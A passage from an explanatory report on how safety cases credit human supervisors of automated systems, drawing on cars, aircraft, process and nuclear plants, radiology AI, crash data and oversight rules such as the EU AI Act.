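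The analysts looked for hazards in two ways. In a hazard and operability study, they took each function, such as detecting the lane markings, and asked what would happen if it were missing, excessive or intermittent. In a systems-theoretic process analysis, they took each command that the driver or the controller can give and asked when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it or mistime it. They found 48 unsafe commands this way, including one in which the system switches itself off while the driver is not paying attention. Many systems switch off because they detect an inattentive driver, which can leave nobody steering.

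The analysts grouped the results of both methods into five hazards. They then rated each hazard in 48 driving situations, which differed in speed, road type, presence of pedestrians and whether the driver was making a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

They repeated the ratings for each automation level, with separate ratings for engaged and disengaged drivers at Level 2. A disengaged driver is technically misusing the system, but ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

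| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Steers too far and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Mishandles the transfer of control between system and driver | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take control) |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

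An unexpected switch-off at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway could send the car into a solid object beside the road. Such a crash can kill (S3), and driving in these conditions is common (E4). The analysts rated the hazard C1 with an attentive driver, which gives ASIL B, but assumed C3 with a disengaged driver, which gives ASIL D.

The analysts assumed the C3 rating as a worst case and did not measure how many distracted drivers would fail. They applied it even at Level 3, where the driver should get a takeover request, because the request might come too late. The table therefore shows how the grade changes when a manufacturer gets no credit for the driver. A manufacturer with good evidence about its own takeover requests could argue for partial credit.

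Brewer and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about relying on a driver to take over suddenly. The automation may have been compensating for something the driver has not noticed, such as reduced tyre grip or a fault that pulls the car to one side. The driver may also not know which functions are still working, since an icon that has gone out is easy to miss. In simulator studies, after less than an hour of automated driving, drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than when driving manually. Brewer and colleagues advise presuming that a Level 2 driver is disengaged unless a reliable mechanism verifies otherwise. This mechanism would need its own safety assessment, because the lower grade for lane centring would depend on it.

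The safety grade of another part of the car can also implicitly rely on the driver. The power-steering analysis graded an unexpected loss of steering assistance ASIL B because it assumed that an attentive driver would be holding the wheel and could steer with more effort. If a Level 3 system steers through the same motor, losing the motor may mean that nobody is steering, so a manufacturer that reuses the part has to check whether its old grade still applies. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, argues more broadly that automation undermines human control as the main way of dealing with hazards, and that engineers need to re-examine controllability where driver and system share control.

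### Why excessive steering is always ASIL D

The individual ratings in NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) show why an attentive driver is not counted on to prevent harm when the system steers too far. At Level 1, the analysts rated an unexpected switch-off C1 in ordinary driving and C0 during a manoeuvre, probably because the driver is already steering. They rated excessive steering C3 in every situation above 40 km/h and C1 or C2 at lower speeds.

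The driver in these cases is attentive but lacks time and effective controls. The car leaves its path immediately, and if the steering force has no limit, the motor might overpower the driver's hands.

Limiting the steering force could change the rating. Becker and colleagues mention that some systems may restrict their steering torque to around 3 newton-metres, which lets the driver override them. A weaker system cannot follow such tight curves, so the designer gains controllability by giving up some of the roads on which the function works, provided that the limit itself is reliable. The BMW test shows why this is worthwhile, since all of its drivers were correcting a system that yielded to small steering movements.

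The ratings still involve judgement. For low-speed driving on an undivided main road with pedestrians present, NHTSA's table for excessive steering lists high exposure and light injuries (E4, S1). The table for an unexpected switch-off lists low exposure and possibly fatal injuries (E2, S3) for the same situation. Both combinations are rated QM here, so the inconsistency does not affect the result, but it could in a closer case.

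### Limits on operator credit in process plants

In process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, an operator who responds to an alarm can also count as a protection layer, a safeguard that can stop an accident even if the others fail. IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, allows plants to claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer that runs through the ordinary control system, including a normal alarm and the operator's response to it.

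Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in ten years, and each failure would cause an overflow if nobody intervened. An operator who responds correctly nine times out of ten reduces the overflow frequency to once in 100 years. If the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, the plant needs another factor of 100 from a different safeguard, such as an automatic shut-off valve. Better operator training would not count towards that factor in the analysis, because the credit for an operator's response is still limited to a factor of ten.

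Even this factor applies to an operator only under certain conditions. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's 2001 guide to layer of protection analysis, the usual method for these calculations, assumes that the action is simple and well documented and that there is a clear indication it is needed. Its example value for an operator with ten minutes to respond is one failure in ten. For an operator with 40 minutes, the guide allows a value as low as one in 100, unless the alarm comes from the ordinary control system.

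The alarm must also be independent of the failure that makes it necessary. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. The operators' level alarms used the same gauge, so the operators received no alarm during the hours when they could have acted. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed until the vapour exploded.

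The car industry's classes look generous by comparison. C2 corresponds to a factor of at least ten and C1 to a factor of at least 100, even though the drivers are members of the public who may have only a second or two to react. Part of the difference is reasonable, because steering back into a lane is a practised reflex, whereas an operator often has to work out what has gone wrong. This reasoning applies less to an automated car that needs its driver to interpret a warning or choose between several responses.

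### Minimum response times in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators and designers often restrict when a safety case can rely on an operator. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. Designers of the EPR, a European reactor, do not rely on actions in the control room during the first 30 minutes of an accident, or on actions elsewhere in the plant during the first hour. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case must work even if they do not.

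The reason is that diagnosis takes time. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, estimated how likely a control-room crew is to have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event:

| Time since the first clear signal | Probability that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement and apply to trained crews working together with written procedures. They suggest that a safety analysis should give a crew no credit for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault within a minute, and credit for only a tenfold reduction in risk after ten minutes.

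More time helps only if the crew has the right information. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours before anyone closed the valve behind it. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They believed there was too much water in the system and reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

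### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case because its pilots were trained professionals with a procedure that could stop the fault. Crashes of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019 together killed 346 people.

Both began with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changes how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. To compensate, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed a large angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down unnecessarily.

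Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to counter any unwanted movement of the stabiliser. It followed US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance in assuming that they would recognise the problem in about one second and react within another three. They would pull back on the control column, use the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back and, if the movement continued, cut off power to the stabiliser motor. The last step came from an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser that pilots had to memorise.

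On this basis Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". US guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), even if a single fault can cause it. A catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and no single fault may cause it. Assuming that the pilots would respond therefore raised the permitted frequency by a factor of up to 10,000, whereas IEC 61511 allows a factor of ten for a normal alarm. The assumption also made the single sensor acceptable. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the design met the certification requirements because of incorrect assumptions about the crew.

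Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the test reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the pilots got none of the warnings that a faulty sensor triggers. Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react would have to correct the full 2.5 degrees, rather than the 1.1 degrees reached after four seconds.

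On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of an imminent stall, and it continued throughout the flight. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but the warnings pointed to several different problems, and neither the manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

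The movement also did not look like a typical runaway stabiliser, because MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the column, which stops a nose-down runaway on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down trim built up until neither pilot could hold the aircraft.

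The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew cut off power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to their destination. The procedure could therefore work, but a safety argument requires it to work for nearly every crew, including those without a third pilot.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash, and they cut off the stabiliser motor as instructed. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the air pressed too hard on the tail for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel, the only remaining way to move the stabiliser. When they restored electrical power, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. The US and French investigation agencies later argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little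 attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. This is a fair criticism of how they flew, but crews distracted by a confusing failure often overlook something else, and the safety analysis should have allowed for that.

The FAA made its own estimate between the two accidents. According to the House committee, it assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, the same share as C1. The fault was so common and severe that, even at this success rate, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the design.

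In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all the alerts from a failure on how pilots respond. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, developed with human factors experts, and for cockpit systems that help crews see which problem to deal with first.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS, which compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. These changes reduce how often the pilots have to intervene and ensure they have enough control when they do. The FAA also required new procedures and simulator training.

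In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with different levels of experience when they evaluate a new airliner, so that the evidence no longer comes only from test pilots.

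## Continuous supervision: how the supervisor's reliability depends on the machine's

Taking credit for a supervising driver means assuming that the driver does not tend to fail when the machine does. Conditions that affect both, such as fog, can make this assumption false. So can the machine's own reliability, because a driver who has watched it work for months has little reason to expect a failure in the next few seconds.

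### The dependence calculation

Suppose that a failure counts as missed if the supervisor overlooks it, reacts too late or reacts wrongly. Then:

rate of uncorrected failures = machine's failure rate × P(person misses the failure)

Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses this product to describe test cars with a human supervisor. The probability that the supervisor misses a failure has to be estimated for the moments when the machine fails, in the conditions that made it fail. A driver who watches the road 95 per cent of the time may still miss far more than 5 per cent of failures.

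If a car fails dangerously once in 100 hours and its driver misses 1 per cent of the failures, the rate of uncorrected failures is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. The developer then improves the car until it fails once in 1,000 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day now meets a failure about every three years instead of every three months, and pays less attention. If the driver misses 20 per cent of these rarer failures, the uncorrected rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is double the rate before the improvement.

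Controllability has also gone from class C1 to C3, so the driver's ability to intervene no longer lowers the ASIL in the table. This happens even though the driver's skill and the car's controls have not changed.

Risk stays the same when the share of failures the driver misses rises by the same factor as the failure rate falls. In the example, the failure rate falls tenfold, so the two cars are equally safe if the driver of the better one misses 10 per cent of its failures. The improvement reduces risk if the driver misses a smaller share than that and increases it if the driver misses a larger one.

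The effect has a ceiling, because nobody can miss more than all of the failures. Once the driver misses 20 per cent, any further improvement of more than fivefold must lower the risk, even if the driver stops watching altogether. A car that fails less than once in 10,000 hours is safer with no supervision than the original car was with its attentive driver. With invented figures for the share missed, the risk falls, rises and falls again:

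| Hours between failures | Share missed | Uncorrected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 9 |

The share of failures that drivers miss can rise even when the number they miss falls. Suppose a car has 100 failures in 10,000 hours, and drivers miss 0.5 per cent of the 90 obvious ones and 5.5 per cent of the 10 subtle ones, for an expected total of one missed failure. If the developer fixes every obvious failure, the share missed rises from 1 to 5.5 per cent, but the expected number falls from 1 to 0.55. The risk goes up only if drivers also get worse at catching the remaining failures, so the argument depends on how people respond to a machine that rarely fails.

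### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic account of that response is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After years of only monitoring, a once-experienced operator may have no more skill than a beginner, yet has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel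 for the process, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Watching is no easier. In Norman Mackworth's best-known vigilance test, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and their performance declined little after that. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. "Cannot" is too strong, because the watchers still caught most of the jumps, but the drop in detection is substantial for a safety argument.

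Some obvious remedies do not help much. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators busy but destroy their trust in it. Alarms can monitor the process, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

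Bainbridge advises relying on an automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If no reliable one is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, the plant should not exist. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either on the real controls or in a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore require the most training, because it gives operators the least practice. Bainbridge argues from earlier research and reports no new measurements, but the argument applies closely to supervised driving, where traffic conflicts often develop in seconds and car buyers rarely get any simulator training.

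### Koopman and Osyk's five regions

Koopman and Osyk apply the same reasoning to safety drivers, the people who supervise automated test cars on public roads. They divide the development of a car into five regions:

1. The car tries to run off the road every few seconds, and any sensible supervisor ends the test.
2. The car fails moderately often. The supervisor stays alert because another failure is likely within minutes, and the main risks are wrong reactions and eventual fatigue.
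3. The car fails infrequently. The supervisor loses focus, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope if the warning comes early enough.
5. The car essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case this belief is wrong, and it is hard to tell how useful the supervisor would be.

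The third region is the "valley of degraded supervision", where the combination of car and driver is most dangerous. The supervisor may be even less reliable in the last two regions, but there are fewer failures to catch. A company whose test cars are improving may be tempted to relax its supervision just as they enter the valley, when it should be making it stricter. Koopman and Osyk therefore want a safety case to show that the supervisor is alert and reacts correctly, and also that the car's pattern of failures suits human supervision.

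Their curves are hypothetical, and nobody has measured one for a real car over its full development. They drew one curve for supervisors who cope well and another for supervisors who cope badly. In the middle region, the test car was less safe than an ordinary car only on the second curve.

Research on visual search gives some idea of how steeply the miss rate rises as targets become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task that resembles baggage screening. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools became 50 times rarer while the share missed rose only about fourfold, so the number missed per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3. That is far from break-even, where the number missed would have stayed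 the same. Drivers could do worse, because they can look away from the road, whereas the searchers had to give an answer for every image.

### Experiments with drivers

The most informative driving experiments took place on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, in which a conflict followed 30 minutes of nearly perfect automated driving. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) analyses the reactions of 76 of these drivers in more detail.

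These 76 people supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car, which made the "automation" highly reliable. The researchers told the participants that the system could not handle some situations, including objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene when these occurred. Sixty had classroom training on this. The car also reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too long or too often.

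After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The participants had three seconds to avoid it, although they could have seen it briefly from 206 metres away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. In the final two seconds, all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

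Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off. Trust predicted crashes much better. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the conflict, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Drivers reported their trust only after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers.

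With 76 drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would crash is about 19 to 39 per cent. Even the lower end is well above the 10 per cent that C2 allows, and the observed share would justify a credit of less than a factor of four. In the BMW test, however, all 18 drivers corrected a sudden drift. Drift is easier to notice because the car visibly departs from its normal behaviour, while a driver approaching an obstacle has to realise that a car still driving normally will not stop. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that hands on the wheel may help more against sudden steering errors than against obstacles.

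The Volvo experiments tested only one level of car reliability, so they don't show how the supervisor's reliability changes with the car's. They also used a track with no other traffic, and 30 minutes is much shorter than the months owners take to get used to their cars.

A newer experiment at the University of Leeds compared supervision with ordinary driving. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, by day and after dark. Each drive contained six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, three of which developed into real hazards. Most people acted before the hazard developed when driving manually, but tended to react only afterwards when supervising. The researchers had told them that the system could not detect any hazards, so a driver can react late without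 overestimating the machine. According to the same paper, earlier simulator studies found no major differences in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving, although in one 40-minute study it deteriorated more during the Level 2 drive.

Better displays might recover some of that time. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews research on silent failures, in which the system misjudges the road and gives no warning. In one experiment, projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen helped drivers respond to such failures. The display lets drivers see that the planned path is wrong before the car reaches the obstacle.

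### Radiologists and wrong AI suggestions

Radiologists have professional training and more time than drivers, but they can still follow a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

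| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Multiplying these error rates as if they were independent would understate how often the system and the reader are both wrong. The system was wrong in 30 per cent of the 40 cases. If the very experienced readers had still erred in only 18 per cent of those cases, both would have been wrong in about 5 per cent of all cases. The readers actually erred in 54.5 per cent of them, so both were wrong in about 16 per cent of all cases. For inexperienced readers the joint error was about 24 per cent, four times what independence would imply. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because correct suggestions may have helped the readers in the other cases.

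The system's wrong suggestions made the readers more likely to choose the wrong answer, a tendency called automation bias. Boredom does not explain the result, because the system erred in nearly a third of the later cases and the readers had to examine every image. A second reader who sees the first reader's conclusion is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who judges the image independently.

The AI was simulated and the error rate was high, so the percentages do not predict what happens in a hospital. Other studies support the direction of the effect, though. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites similar results for pathology and for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. People can also reject good advice, as five radiology societies point out in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing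 and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Their statement says that recent studies cast doubt on the premise that a reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

### Crash and insurance data

If supervised automation worked as two independent layers of protection, cars with it should crash less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have checked whether BMW and Nissan cars with such systems have fewer crashes. IIHS (2024) summarises the results.

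In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with the warning and braking features had 13 per cent fewer such claims, or 25 per cent fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Adding partial automation to the BMWs brought no statistically significant further reduction.

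Insurance claims could hide a benefit because they include many low-speed collisions on roads where drivers seldom use these systems. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports to study rear-end and lane-departure crashes separately by road type. The Nissan system initially appeared effective. On motorways and similar roads, cars with it had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than cars with emergency braking alone, and 25 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone.

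But the reductions were even larger, at 43 and 31 per cent, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely switch the system on. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one cause, since cars with the system tended to have them and the advantage in lane departures was largest in the dark. For BMW, partial automation was not associated with significantly fewer lane departures. Such comparisons can easily mislead, as when an early HLDI bulletin concluded that Nissan's system was preventing crashes.

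The data do not record whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, so the data cannot rule out a benefit from newer systems. They also cannot separate effects that might cancel out, such as fewer crashes because cars keep a longer distance and more crashes because drivers stop watching. Statements by the institute's staff in 2026 differ in emphasis. Its president, David Harkey, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can have a safety benefit, but he worried about distraction. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that people were more likely to do other things while using them.

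The data are much clearer for emergency braking. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine monitors, so boredom doesn't degrade the monitoring during the long wait for a rare event.

### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the car's operator was looking at a phone. The crash is the best-known failure of supervised testing. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement.

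Uber's design made sense only if the operator was watching. Uber had given the operator sole responsibility for emergencies and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began.

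The company had also weakened its supervision. A few months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator had driven the same route more than 70 times. Cameras recorded the inside of the car, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. On the final trip the operator spent about a third of the time looking away from the road, and looked up about a second before the impact.

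In 2019 the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and oversight, and for lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

*The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that the software's errors were not the issue, because companies test such cars to find defects and employ safety drivers because they expect defects. The safety argument does have to hold for a car that makes mistakes. But the software also mattered to the supervision, because an operator who sees the car complete the same route dozens of times comes to believe that watching is unnecessary. When Uber resumed tests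 on public roads that December, it put two people in the front seats and monitored them in real time.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control and requires constant supervision by the driver. The US road safety agency spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers had not supervised it. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency examined roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. In 59 of those crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

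In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that the company did not agree with the agency's findings. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver.

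NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. By then at least 20 cars with the update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency covered the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that the agency then asked Tesla how it had used human behaviour to test the update. The crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because some would happen even with a good remedy, but the unchanged warning timing with the camera covered is an obvious gap.

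The agency has since investigated Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles traffic lights and lane changes. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars over traffic violations and crashes. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that one person died in these crashes and that the software did not alert drivers quickly enough because the cameras were not picking out hazards. Fog and glare can also impair the driver's view.

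### Driver monitoring

Manufacturers can reply that they now measure the driver's attention instead of assuming it. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car issues warnings if the driver looks away. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car can slow down or disable the assistance feature. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems in Europe and elsewhere, requires such monitoring.

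How much monitoring helps depends on why drivers miss failures. Suppose that attentive drivers miss 1 per cent of failures and inattentive drivers miss 60 per cent. If drivers are inattentive 32 per cent of the time, they miss about 20 per cent overall, as in the example of the improved car. Monitoring has to cut inattentive time roughly in half, to about 15 per cent, to reach the break-even share of 10 per cent missed, which a good camera might achieve.

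The main objection to this reasoning comes from the Volvo experiments, in which reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but 28 per cent still crashed. A camera that tracks where drivers look cannot detect that they expect the car to brake. If drivers who are watching the road miss 28 per cent of failures, even perfect eye monitoring would not bring the car in the example back to break-even. The experiments tested one kind of conflict at short notice, so drivers may miss a much smaller share of failures that are easier to recognise.

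Monitoring can also fail to detect inattention. In a September 2026 letter, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress, asked the Department of Transportation to act on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. NBC News had collected the videos, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Some drivers said they had defeated the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses. The letter also objected to a message the car showed when it detected drowsiness. EcoloAuto's *Somnolence détectée, FSD suggéré* (2026) reports that the message told drivers to stay focused with Full Self-Driving, which needs supervision that a drowsy driver is unfit to provide.

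The forty-three videos show that a sleeping driver can get past the monitoring, so an argument cannot treat the monitoring as infallible. They cannot be used to estimate how common this is, because nobody knows how many hours of driving they represent.

Tesla's published figures suggest the opposite. Tesla claims a crash rate with Full Self-Driving 4.1 times lower than in manual driving, according to Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées*. The figures cover 100 million kilometres in five European countries between April and August 2026, and include 12 collisions with the system in use. If the comparison were fair, it would suggest that the car and its supervisor work well together, but Tesla chose the data and the method without an independent audit, and drivers may prefer to use the system on easier roads. The safety file behind the European approval might help settle the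 matter, but Tesla asked for it to remain sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine supervises. De Winter, at Delft University of Technology, used a simulator and 91 people to study a design in which an eye tracker activates automated control only when the driver is distracted. The car does not signal that the backup is available, so that drivers do not come to depend on it. Drivers lose the comfort of automation, which is what most buyers want from it, but the machine does the tedious watching.

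### Whether oversight rules require proof

Many laws require human oversight of automated systems, but few specify how well it has to work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules can apply to medical imaging software, but cars are mostly outside them because they have their own approval system.

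Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors an overseer may miss, and it does not explicitly require a trial with real overseers. Warning radiologists about automation bias could satisfy much of its wording, although clinicians in the chest X-ray research followed bad advice despite a warning. The Act does not clearly require evidence that people catch the errors, but an assessor could reasonably ask for it, because the oversight has to be "effective" and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have defined in advance.

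For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a watch list, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This safeguard is more concrete, but both people see the same suggested match, and the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt that their errors would be independent.

US policy on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a 2012 Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires realistic testing of the weapons but does not quantify "appropriate". The US delegation to UN talks said that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex has control but exercises little judgement. This applies equally to drivers and radiologists.

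Vehicle rules are more specific, but they tend to regulate what is easy to measure. When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote their paper, European rules required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, but they found in an experiment that holding the wheel did not help drivers avoid an obstacle.

To support a claim that supervisors catch 99 per cent of failures, a manufacturer would need 299 failures without a miss, which would take about 300,000 hours of supervised driving at one failure per 1,000 hours. Staging failures more often would shorten the test, but drivers who expect failures watch more closely, so the result would be too favourable. Airport security services avoid this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images during normal work, but a carmaker cannot safely stage obstacles for its customers on public roads. It can surprise several hundred people once each on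 a test track, as Volvo did with 76, but they would have seen the car perform well for only 30 minutes, while owners see this for months.

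## Taking over on request: how long the machine must keep working

At Level 3 the driver may read or watch a film until a takeover request comes. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on the driver noticing a rare failure unaided, which is the weakest premise of supervised driving. Instead, the machine has to detect its own limits, warn the driver and keep driving safely until the driver is ready.

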